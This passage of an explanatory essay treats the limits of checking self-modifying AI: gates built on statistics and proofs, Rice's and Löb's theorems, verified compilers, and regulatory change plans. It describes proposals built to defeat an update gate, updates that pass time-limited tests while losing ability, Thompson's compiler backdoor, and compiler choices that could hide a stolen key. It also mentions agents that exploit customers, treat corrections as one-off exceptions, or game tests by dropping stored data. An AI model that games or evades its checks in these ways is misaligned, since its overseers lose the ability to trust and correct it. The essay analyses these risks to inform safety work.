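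However, the gate can accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 20% and the best model in the family has an error of 5%, the gate can accept at most 15 changes that each remove one percentage point. This shows a weakness in Scrivens's second condition, which requires endless accepted changes but doesn't require them to be useful. A system could meet the condition by making harmless, pointless edits forever, but a system under the Two-Gate rule could fail it by reaching the best permitted model and stopping.

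### What the rule assumes

The Two-Gate guarantee requires training and validation examples to be drawn independently from the same unchanging source. An agent that affects its own future data, for instance by changing how customers behave, violates this requirement. The system must also pick the model in its current family that best fits the training data. If it changes several parts of itself at once, the capacity limit must cover all the combinations.

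The limit is hard to apply to large models. Ignoring constant factors, *ε* is about the square root of the ratio of *K* to the number of validation examples. With a *K* of 100, an *ε* of 0.02 requires about 250,000 examples. With a *K* of a million and 10,000 examples, the formula gives an *ε* of 10, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than worst-case bounds predict, but argue that past success offers no general guarantee once a system can keep enlarging the set of models it chooses from. They leave open how to calculate a usable limit for real agents.

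The gate must also stay fixed, or change only in ways that preserve the limit. Otherwise the system could raise *K* and then pass every check. Attestation of the gate's code and settings can reveal such a change.

### Learning and safety

The rule protects a system's ability to learn but does not ensure safety. Suppose a shop trains an agent to predict which message will persuade a customer to buy. A new version that exploits lonely customers may predict sales more accurately, stay within the capacity limit and pass both gates.

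The ability to learn still matters for safety because people may need to correct the system later. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers argue that a system with too much capacity relative to the available feedback can treat each correction as an isolated exception. If the shop tells the agent to stop exploiting one lonely customer, the agent may memorise that case and continue exploiting others. The researchers therefore treat acceptable behaviour now and the ability to be corrected later as separate requirements. The Two-Gate rule helps with later correction, but the shop needs another check for current behaviour.

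## What no checker of self-modifications can decide

Scrivens's ball verifier and the Two-Gate rule avoid harmful changes partly by refusing many good ones. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues proved that every fully automatic gate faces a version of this trade-off. If proposals can be arbitrary programs, a gate that always reaches a verdict will accept at least one change that is not an improvement or reject at least one that is. Faster computers and more test data do not remove this limit, because it follows from what programs can do.

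### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

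CSER, a research centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, gives an example in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that shows why this applies to safety. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever does something unsafe. Given a harmless program that may or may not finish, we could write a new program that runs it and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when the harmless one finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

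Rice's theorem also limits update gates, which compare two programs instead of judging one. If the current program is known to fail at its task, the improvements are exactly the programs that succeed, and the theorem rules out a procedure that identifies all of them. Moser and colleagues also give an explicit method for constructing, for any gate, a proposal on which that gate fails.

### A program that consults the gate

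The proof uses a simple score. For a program *p*, *J*(*p*) = 1 if *p* eventually outputs 1 when started on the input 0, and *J*(*p*) = 0 otherwise, including when *p* never finishes. Let the current program *p* have a score of 0, and let *V* be any gate that always finishes. The proposed replacement, *q*, works as follows.

1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs the gate on itself, computing *V*(*p*, *q*).
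3. If the gate accepts, *q* outputs 0. If the gate rejects, *q* outputs 1.

| Gate's verdict on *q* | Output of *q* | Score of *q* | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0, the same as *p* | It accepted a change that is no improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1, higher than *p* | It rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

The gate is wrong either way. Step 2 always finishes because the gate does.

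Step 1 may look impossible, since a program that contained a full copy of itself would have to be longer than itself. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can get around this. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain, such a program has two parts: a template stored as data, and instructions that fill in the template with the template itself. The same trick works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the instruction itself:

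Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Developers could add a rule to the gate that recognises *q*, but the same construction would then produce a new *q* that defeats the new gate. A better score doesn't help either. The proof works even if *J* measures exactly what people want, as long as *J* depends only on a program's behaviour and can differ between programs. An agent's average reward over many conversations is one such score.

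The recipe needs a proposal that depends on the gate's verdict. An agent that can run its own test suite meets this condition directly. Moser and colleagues point out that an agent without such access may learn to predict the verdict from the gate's past decisions or a reviewer's comments.

They also consider several ways of escaping the result:

- **Search.** A procedure that looks through proposals for an improvement fails too, because somebody can write a proposal generator that consults the procedure in the same way.
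- **Randomness.** If a gate that flips coins were reliably more often right than wrong on every proposal, a program could work through all the possible coin flips and take the likelier verdict, which would give the perfect gate that the theorem rules out.
- **Secrecy.** Hiding the gate's code makes a bad proposal harder to find, but the proposal still exists.

The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes. It leaves open whether people would judge the difficult proposals any better.

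### What time limits restore

Moser and colleagues also prove that the impossibility disappears if the gate scores programs only on what they achieve within a fixed time. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within a million steps, and the gate receives a list of at most 20 proposals. The gate can run the current program and every proposal for a million steps each, then pick the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. If the time for generating each proposal is also limited, the gate always finishes. It picks a proposal that raises the score whenever the list contains one, and otherwise picks none.

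The program *q* is harmless here because the gate takes more than a million steps to run. If *q* runs the gate inside itself, it exceeds its own time limit and scores 0, so the gate's rejection is correct. The limits can vary between proposals, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts testing.

The guarantee is harder to obtain for an agent that interacts with the world, because the gate then needs a finite list of possible actions and observations, the exact probability of every observation, and a limit on the agent's computing time at each step. Even then, there may be too many cases to check. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. For a customer service agent, nobody knows the exact probabilities of what customers will say, so a gate has to rely on samples and will have some rate of error.

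### Accepted updates that make a system worse

A time-limited score also leaves out anything a program would have done after the limit. Moser and colleagues prove that a system can raise its time-limited score in every round while its true score falls.

Suppose a coding agent has ten tasks, and the gate allows 60 seconds for each. The original agent solves all ten but takes 90 seconds on each, so it scores zero. Each update makes the agent fast at one task and unable to solve another.

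| Version | Solved within 60 seconds (gate's score) | Solved in 90 seconds | Never solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by its own measure, yet the agent ends up losing half its abilities. None of the updates queried the gate or was designed to deceive it. Adding more tasks wouldn't reveal the loss if they all had the same time limit, so larger samples, which protect a statistical gate from chance errors, don't help here.

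This matters for safety because careful behaviour is often slow. An agent that looks up every supplier before paying an invoice may run out of time on a test that a less careful agent passes.

On a test with a 120-second limit, the original agent would score ten points and version 5 only five. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend short tests every round and an occasional longer test. The longer test reveals the loss only if someone has kept the earlier version or its results, and it still misses anything that takes more than 120 seconds. It is an open question how fast such losses can grow when the system that proposes updates adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

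### Whether only unchanging systems can be certified

Moser and colleagues do not claim that safe self-improvement is impossible. Gumbau Mezquita comes closer to that view in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), a paper on whether anyone can certify that a safe system will stay safe after its next change.

The argument applies Rice's theorem a second time. It assumes a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and that the successor's behaviour depends only on the behaviour of the program it replaces. A program keeps its safety status if it is safe and its successor is too, or if both are unsafe. Under the assumption, whether a program keeps its status depends only on its behaviour. If some programs keep their status and others do not, Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether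 it keeps its status.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, even if their code still changes. The paper counts such systems as narrow. On this view, full generality conflicts with certified lasting safety, so better engineering won't eventually produce an AI with both. Having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor would have to be just as general to understand everything the first might do, and it would then need to be certified too.

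The conclusion is stronger than the theorem behind it, because it concerns a program already known to be safe, while the theorem covers all programs, including those whose current safety is unknown. In the paper's own example, the desired property is that a program gives an answer for every input, and each update produces a program that answers at most one input. Anyone who knows that the current version has the property can predict with certainty that the next version won't. For some other update rules, no general method can predict whether the next version will be safe, even when the current one is known to be, but each such rule needs its own proof.

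A system can also keep changing while one of its safety properties stays certain. Suppose the shop's refund agent can rewrite itself in any way, but a separate payment program, which the agent cannot alter, rejects any refund above $100. The agent's behaviour may never settle down, but a proof about the short payment program is enough to guarantee that no refund exceeds $100. Gumbau Mezquita discusses protective monitors of this kind and accepts that the theorem need not apply to a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes. Gumbau Mezquita regards the lost freedom as a trade-off for the guarantee, which seems fair. But the system can still be allowed some changes, so the choice is how much freedom to give it.

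### Systems built to stop

In an earlier paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for building such guarantees into AI systems from the start. They accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems, and propose instead assembling systems from parts with proven properties and making sure that every system eventually stops.

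An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer, so it always finishes. A checker could in principle try all 2^*L* possible inputs of *L* bits. In practice there are too many, since even a 20-character message, at 8 bits per character, has about 10⁴⁸ possibilities.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each answer as the network produces it. A judge program examines each answer and replaces any that fails its test with a fixed answer known to be acceptable. For the invoice program described earlier, the judge could be a few lines of code that release a payment only if the supplier is registered. It would have stopped the payment on invoice 501 even though nobody knew about the hidden code. Like the $100 limit, this guarantee holds after any change to the model, as long as the judge stays the same.

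The approach requires a judge that recognises unacceptable answers and a system that produces an answer for it to examine. Melo and colleagues consider writing the judge the main difficulty in practice. A single call to a language model ends within a fixed number of tokens, but an agent may keep calling the model without ever reaching a final answer. The simplest remedy is a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. Another is to design the agent's goal so that the penalty for continuing eventually exceeds any possible reward, although this works only if the agent pursues that goal.

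In reply, Gumbau Mezquita argues that requiring systems to be finite and to halt only replaces one difficulty with others. Checking one system on one finite machine is possible in principle, but in the worst case it may take impossibly long. Chess is a finite game, for example, yet no computer could examine all of its roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. A certificate for one machine also doesn't cover others. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general procedure can decide whether a property holds across all finite structures, which Gumbau Mezquita takes to include every possible hardware configuration.

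The point about time is correct, but Melo and colleagues concede it. They say that a system that halts can be checked in principle, not that the check is practical or that the system will pass. The point also concerns the worst case, which developers can avoid by choosing what they build. The point about hardware is weaker. A hospital needs assurance about the machines it uses, not about every machine that could exist. Where a wider guarantee is useful, people can often prove it for a particular program, even though no procedure works for all programs. For instance, the payment program's $100 limit does not depend on how much memory the computer has.

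### What a sound gate has to reject

CSER made a similar point in 2021, in response to an earlier argument, based on Rice's theorem, that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers study particular programs and can write them to be easier to check. CSER adds that an AI system need not be able to run arbitrary programs, and cautions that complex systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

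An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine exists to write and run new code, so it can't easily follow the advice not to run arbitrary programs. Its developers could still restrict which new code they accept. Moser and colleagues describe a gate that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a fixed checker can confirm. Checking a proof always finishes, and if the proof system is sound, the gate accepts only changes that are improvements. The original Gödel machine works this way.

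Such a gate can't be complete, and Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements. With the simple score used above, proving that *q* improves on *p* requires proving that *p* never outputs 1. If *p* runs forever without an answer, watching it for any length of time can't prove this, and no sound proof system contains a proof for every such program.

The theorem doesn't show how many of the changes the gate misses are useful. Estimating this requires looking at a gate in use. A good example is the eBPF verifier, the part of Linux that screens programs such as AEGIS's monitors before they run in the kernel.

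Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rex*, examined 72 cases in which developers of popular eBPF projects changed a program because of a problem with the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72. In 27 cases, the developers split or simplified a program that was too large or complex for the verifier to analyse within its limits. One caching system was designed to need only two programs, but its developers had to divide it into seven.

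Jia and colleagues looked specifically for changes made to satisfy the verifier, so their sample doesn't show how often rejections are mistaken. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives a better indication. It collected 936 reports from sources such as programming forums and code repositories, and reproduced 235 rejections on one recent version of Linux. In 191 of these, the program had a real fault. In the other 44, or 19%, the program's source code was correct, and the fix had to be made in the compiler, the verifier or the surrounding set-up. People tend to report the rejections that puzzle them, so the share among all rejections may differ.

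These figures suggest that a conservative gate can be useful despite what it rejects. They may not apply to AI systems, because the eBPF verifier checks fairly simple properties, such as whether a program reads only the memory it is allowed to read. A gate that required proof that a neural network with new weights gives honest answers would currently reject every change, because nobody knows how to state that property precisely, let alone prove it.

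Engineering can also reduce the number of good changes that a sound gate rejects. Jia and colleagues built Rex, an alternative to the eBPF verifier in which developers write programs in a restricted form of Rust. The compiler checks many safety properties, and other protections operate while the program runs. A timer stops any program that runs too long, so Rex doesn't try to predict whether a program will finish. Rex accepts programs that the verifier would have refused, and they run about as fast as their eBPF equivalents. But users have to trust the Rust compiler and a more complicated set of runtime protections.

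The timer avoids the halting problem by stopping every program, so nobody has to predict which ones would have stopped on their own. Developers of self-modifying AI can likewise avoid prediction for any property that a simple outside mechanism can enforce, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted addresses. They can't yet do this for honest advice or sound medical judgement, because no simple mechanism can recognise a violation when it occurs.

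## Verified compilers: self-modification with proof

A spending limit stops a harmful payment when an agent tries to make it, while a proof can rule the payment out before the agent's new code runs. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-modifying AI that relies on proofs alone.

### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a problem solver (possibly a poor one), a proof searcher, and a list of axioms, which are statements it may assume without proof. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and a utility function *u*, which measures expected future reward. The machine then changes itself in three steps.

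1. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's software, along with proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that *u*(run this rewrite now) > *u*(keep the current code and go on searching).
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The expected value of continuing to search already includes every better rewrite that the search could find later, so a proof that rewriting now has a higher expected value also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the axioms are consistent.

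Some of these proofs would be easy. If a small edit doubles the speed of the proof searcher, the machine may be able to prove that the edit is worth the time it takes without calculating the exact value of *u*. But most useful changes to an AI agent depend on the outside world. To prove that a new prompt will help a coding agent solve more of its users' problems, the machine would need axioms describing what users ask for, and nobody has written them. Like any sound gate, the machine must reject improvements it can't prove.

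The search is also extremely slow. The initial searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs less time. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a program of length *l* gets about 1/*K*ˡ of the time. With ten instructions, a program of length 30 gets one part in 10³⁰. Schmidhuber proves that this search is as fast as possible except for a constant factor, but for that program the factor is 10³⁰. The Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design, and the Darwin Gödel Machine replaced its proofs with tests.

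### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A system that relies on proofs must also decide whether to trust the proofs of its successor. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system, *T*, proves the action safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
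2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can't prove step 2. In 1955, Martin Löb showed that if *T* can handle basic arithmetic and proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", then *T* also proves *φ*. So if *T* could prove step 2 for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much like the program that obtains a copy of its own code. Let *ψ* be the sentence "If *T* proves this sentence, then *φ* is true", and suppose *T* has proved "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true".

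1. If *T* proves *ψ*, then *T* can also prove that it has done so, because it can check its own proofs. Combining this with *ψ*, *T* proves *φ*.
2. By the assumption, *φ* is then true. So if *T* proves *ψ*, *φ* is true.
3. That conclusion is exactly what *ψ* states, so *T* has now proved *ψ*.
4. By step 2, *φ* is true.

*T* can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves *φ*, whatever *φ* happens to be.

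The theorem does not show that the successor is unsafe. If the agent knows that the successor will pay a particular invoice, it can check the proof for that payment. But a successor is mainly useful for taking actions the agent hasn't worked out in advance, and the agent has no general reason to trust those actions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Researchers have proposed several ways round it:

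- The agent can use a stronger proof system than its successor. With an extra assumption, the stronger system can prove that the weaker one is trustworthy. However, each generation is weaker than the last, so an agent that starts with ten extra levels can approve only ten generations.
- The agent can assume an endless series of levels, so that its successors need not become weaker. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a version of this in a proof program called HOL4 in 2015. It requires strong assumptions about the existence of very large infinite sets.
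- The agent can use probabilities instead of certainties. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later estimates. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and it is far too slow for practical use.
- People can choose a fixed proof checker, assume that it is sound, and require a proof for every new version. The system then never has to prove that the checker is trustworthy, but it can't replace the checker either.

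Verified compilers use a fixed checker.

### How a compiler builds its successor

A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so it can compile itself. *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, a post from the blog Structure and Guarantees, proposes using such compilers to study safe self-improvement in AI.

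A compiler is correct if, for every source program, the machine code it produces gives the same outputs as the source program on the same inputs. Suppose *M*₀ is the machine code of a correct compiler, *S*₁ is the source code of an improved version, and somebody has proved that *S*₁ describes a correct compiler.

1. *M*₀ compiles *S*₁ into new machine code, *M*₁.
2. Because *M*₀ is correct, *M*₁ behaves as *S*₁ describes.
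3. Because *S*₁ describes a correct compiler, *M*₁ is correct.

*M*₁ can then compile the next version, *S*₂, and the same argument applies. The thousandth version is as trustworthy as the first, whereas with a statistical gate that has a constant error rate, the chance of at least one error grows with every change.

Repeatedly compiling a compiler's source code *S* soon stops helping. If *M*₀ compiles *S* into *M*₁, and *M*₁ compiles *S* into *M*₂, then *M*₂ may run faster than *M*₁ because a better compiler produced it. But *M*₁ and *M*₂ perform the same translation, so *M*₂ compiles *S* into another copy of itself. Further progress requires new source code or a time-limited search, in which a faster compiler can try more alternatives. The post imagines a compiler that searches huge numbers of programs in parallel.

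The proof covers what programs do, not how fast they run. Developers can measure speed with ordinary tests, and if the results are misleading, the compiler is slower but still correct. Proving correctness and testing speed is much easier than the Gödel machine's task of proving that each change is an improvement.

### The "trusting trust" problem

In 1984, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an attack that exploits a compiler's ability to compile itself. An attacker who wants a secret way into a login program takes four steps.

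1. Edit the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a backdoor.
2. Edit it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these edits.
3. Compile the edited compiler and install it.
4. Restore the original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every new login program and copies the code that does this into every new compiler. Nobody can find the backdoor by reading the source. Attestation may not help either, because a reviewer who rebuilds the login program with the infected compiler will approve the hash of the infected version.

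A proof about *S*₁ protects *M*₁ only if *M*₀ is correct, so somebody has to produce the first machine code without trusting an older compiler. CakeML's developers did this for their verified compiler, which compiles a version of the ML language, in work first published in 2014. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved it correct. HOL4 then applied the function to the compiler's own code by a long series of logical deductions, which produced machine code and a theorem that this machine code implements the compiler.

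No earlier compiler translated that code, so none could have inserted a backdoor. But HOL4 is a compiled program too, so its users still have to trust the software and hardware that run it. The CakeML project has also verified a proof checker, Candle, down to its machine code. In line with Löb's theorem, the proof that Candle is sound needs an assumption about sets that Candle's own logic can't prove.

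Most verified compilers can't compile themselves. The post gives the example of CompCert, which compiles C but is written in the language of Rocq, another proof assistant. Fiat Cryptography, a project of the post's author, compiles a subset of Rocq's language that is too limited for writing a compiler.

Another way to avoid trusting a compiler is to prove facts about its output. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof that covers everything a program does on Linux, starting from its machine code for x86, the type of processor in most servers. A backdoor that changed the program's behaviour would make the proof fail, no matter which compiler inserted it.

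### Gaps in a short specification

Verified self-compilation works because the specification fits in a sentence and never has to change. A reviewer who has understood the specification doesn't need to reread it, even if the compiler's code grows to ten times its original length. However, even a specification this simple can have gaps.

CakeML's theorem allows a compiled program to stop early if it runs out of memory, so a compiler whose programs all stopped immediately for that reason would still satisfy it. This gap does little harm because users would notice at once, but the post describes others that could go unnoticed.

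A program usually has many correct translations. For instance, when the order of two instructions doesn't matter, a compiler can choose either order, and each such choice can carry one bit of information. If a company compiles programs for many customers who keep their source code secret, its compiler could use 256 of these choices to hide one customer's 256-bit encryption key in another customer's program while still translating every program correctly.

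A program can also leak information through timing. An email server might return the same messages in every case but take longer when the boss's inbox is full. Even if the total time is constant, another program on the same machine may be able to observe when the server writes to memory.

The post suggests defining a set of acceptable behaviours, each fully determined, and letting the system choose one. The choice must not depend on secrets. The system then "gets to surprise us exactly once", and afterwards its behaviour stays within a range people have approved. The post's author has used a similar method to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks.

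Compilers for AI software can often speed up a neural network by adding numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Requiring identical outputs would rule out many of these speedups, but a specification that allows small differences has to set a limit on their size.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the main obstacle to this was the labor of writing proofs. CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the kernel itself at only 8,700 lines of C.

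In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries after a few weeks' work. They started from fuzz tests, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the process.

1. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each test into a precise statement: for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
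2. Claude wrote a proof of the statement. When it found bugs, it patched them.
3. Rocq's kernel, the part of the program that checks proofs, confirmed that the proof was valid.

The proof covers every possible input under 64 megabytes, while a fuzz test might try a few billion. The number of possible inputs under that size has more than 150 million digits.

Comparing this project with seL4 exaggerates the progress somewhat. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, a much stronger result than showing that it doesn't crash. Claude's proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor less common than x86. They cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, and some other targets remained unproved.

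The cost of writing proofs has still fallen greatly. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the project's size in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion lines. At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines per person-year, even 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years, although machine-written proofs may use more lines for the same result.

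People can rely on these proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an ideal task for language models because a small checker rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks. An update gate could likewise accept a proof from an untrusted agent.

The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme case. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof is 17.4 million lines long and that six checkers have confirmed it. Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has read because the hypothesis is short and they long ago agreed on what it means.

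### What becomes scarce when proofs are cheap

Even if AI can write the proofs, people still have to state correctly what it should prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has already moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but other evidence supports their argument. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed. A proof checker can't detect such mistakes, because it checks the proof only against the theorem as written in the file.

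An agent that optimises for an incomplete requirement may abandon whatever the requirement leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. It passed every test. Lorica contrasts this with lean-zip, a compression program that has to satisfy

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

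for every file *x*. With that requirement proved, an agent can try aggressive changes without risking the data, so Lorica suggests that proofs could make AI development faster. The equation isn't a complete specification, because a program that leaves every file unchanged also satisfies it. As with a compiler's speed, developers can measure how much smaller the files become.

A proof also protects only the code it covers. According to *who watches the watchers*, ten AI agents built lean-zip and proved it correct. A later test with Claude, summarised on samsclass.info, ran the program 105 million times and found two bugs, both outside the verified code.

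Anthropic and Theorem could write their specifications quickly because almost every program should run without crashing. Most requirements are specific to one program and often unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break these unwritten rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The invoice program from the earlier example would pass a no-crash proof, since it pays the stranger and then exits normally. To rule out that payment, the company would have to specify that the program pays only registered suppliers.

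For some changes, the old version can serve as the specification. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic proved that a faster version of an arithmetic library was equivalent to the original. This approach suits any self-modification that should make a system faster or cheaper to run without changing what it does. It doesn't help when the purpose is to change the system's behaviour, for example to make its medical diagnoses more accurate.

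### How much self-modification proofs could permit

The project by Anthropic and Theorem is strong evidence that engineering can expand what can be verified. A gate that requires proof may have to reject a useful change today because the proof would take too much work, then accept it next year because an AI can write the proof. For a component with an exact specification, such as a compiler or a payment limit, the gate could check each new version's proof and issue a new reference value automatically. An agent could then rewrite that component any number of times, and a relying party would need to trust only the gate, its proof checker and the specification.

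However, nobody has an equally exact specification of safe behaviour for a general AI system. A compiler's specification can be exact because researchers have defined programming languages mathematically. A rule against deceiving users would have to define what the AI believes and what the user will conclude from its answer. Nobody can yet express either as a property of a network's weights. The post's menu of safe behaviours has the same problem. Every option on it is supposed to respect human rights, but the post doesn't explain how anyone would establish that.

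An AI could draft the specification as well as the proof, but a mistake in the specification would let a harmful version pass with a valid proof. Guo and colleagues found that tests written by models can share the mistaken assumptions of the programs they test, and specifications written by models could have the same fault. People therefore need to review the specification, but a complete specification of good medical advice might be as long and as hard to check as the software it describes.

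One answer is to specify only the parts that people can define exactly. The post leaves open whether today's deep-learning systems could meet a good definition of alignment, and suggests also considering intelligent systems designed to be easier to specify. A hospital could already ask for proof that the software around its AI assistant never issues a prescription without a doctor's signature and never sends records to an unlisted address. Those guarantees would hold after any change to the assistant's weights, but they would not stop a busy doctor from signing a prescription for the wrong drug if the new weights led the assistant to recommend it.

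## Rules that tie permitted changes to a plan for checking them

Nobody can yet prove that a medical AI with new weights will recommend the right drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before they go on sale, accepts less than proof and lets manufacturers describe changes in advance, along with the tests that each new version must pass. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different rule for companies whose AI models help build their successors.

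### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of future changes together with the device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

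Caption Guidance, a device that tells a user how to move an ultrasound probe to get clear images of the heart, has such a plan. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In one supporting study, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists used the software, and five cardiologists assessed their images. The nurses obtained images good enough for diagnosis. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical devices, the FDA called the product notable partly because its maker had used a change control plan.

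A plan has three parts. The entries below are invented, for software of the same kind.

| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker intends to make | Retrain the model on scans from more hospitals |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | Have nurses scan 300 new patients, and release the new version only if they get usable images of at least 90% |
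| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | More usable scans of heavier patients, but a risk of worse guidance for others |

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any version that follows it without a new submission. Four cases show where the limits lie:

- A retrained version gets usable images of 93% of the patients. The maker can release it.
- A version gets usable images of 87%. The maker can't release it under the plan.
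- The maker wants the software to guide lung scans too. The plan covers only heart scans, so the maker has to apply again.
- The maker wants to lower the threshold to 85%. This would change the plan itself, which generally also requires a new submission.

The last case is the most relevant to self-modification. The maker uses the plan to decide which updates to release, but can't loosen its requirements. A retrained model may behave differently from its predecessor in ways nobody foresaw, but it still has to meet a standard that the FDA reviewed beforehand.

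The gate is a statistical test, so it can give the wrong result. A version that gets usable images of only 88% of all patients would still reach 90% in a group of 300 about 16% of the time. If the maker tested four such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 50%. A plan can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or requiring a larger test for later versions.

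The maker runs the tests and keeps the results, which FDA inspectors can examine but hospitals usually can't. Attestation could show a hospital that its machine runs a version the maker has released under the plan, but the hospital would still depend on the maker's honesty and the FDA's inspections for everything else.

### Changes fixed in advance under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption for high-risk AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education and biometrics. The provider of such a system must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification".

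Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the provider will keep the system compliant as it changes.

The exemption is weaker than the FDA's plan in one respect. The FDA reviews every plan, whereas the AI Act lets the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems. A provider could therefore write a vague description of future changes and then approve it itself. A market regulator might object, but only after the system was in use.

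The exemption also has little practical effect so far. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments delaying them are now in force. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates:

- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems
- August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products

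According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 43 is in section 5, so the delay doesn't directly cover it. However, section 1 determines which systems are high-risk, and section 3 requires providers to carry out the assessment. Until those sections apply, providers don't have to carry out the assessment, so an exemption from it has no effect.

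### How much research AI does at the frontier laboratories

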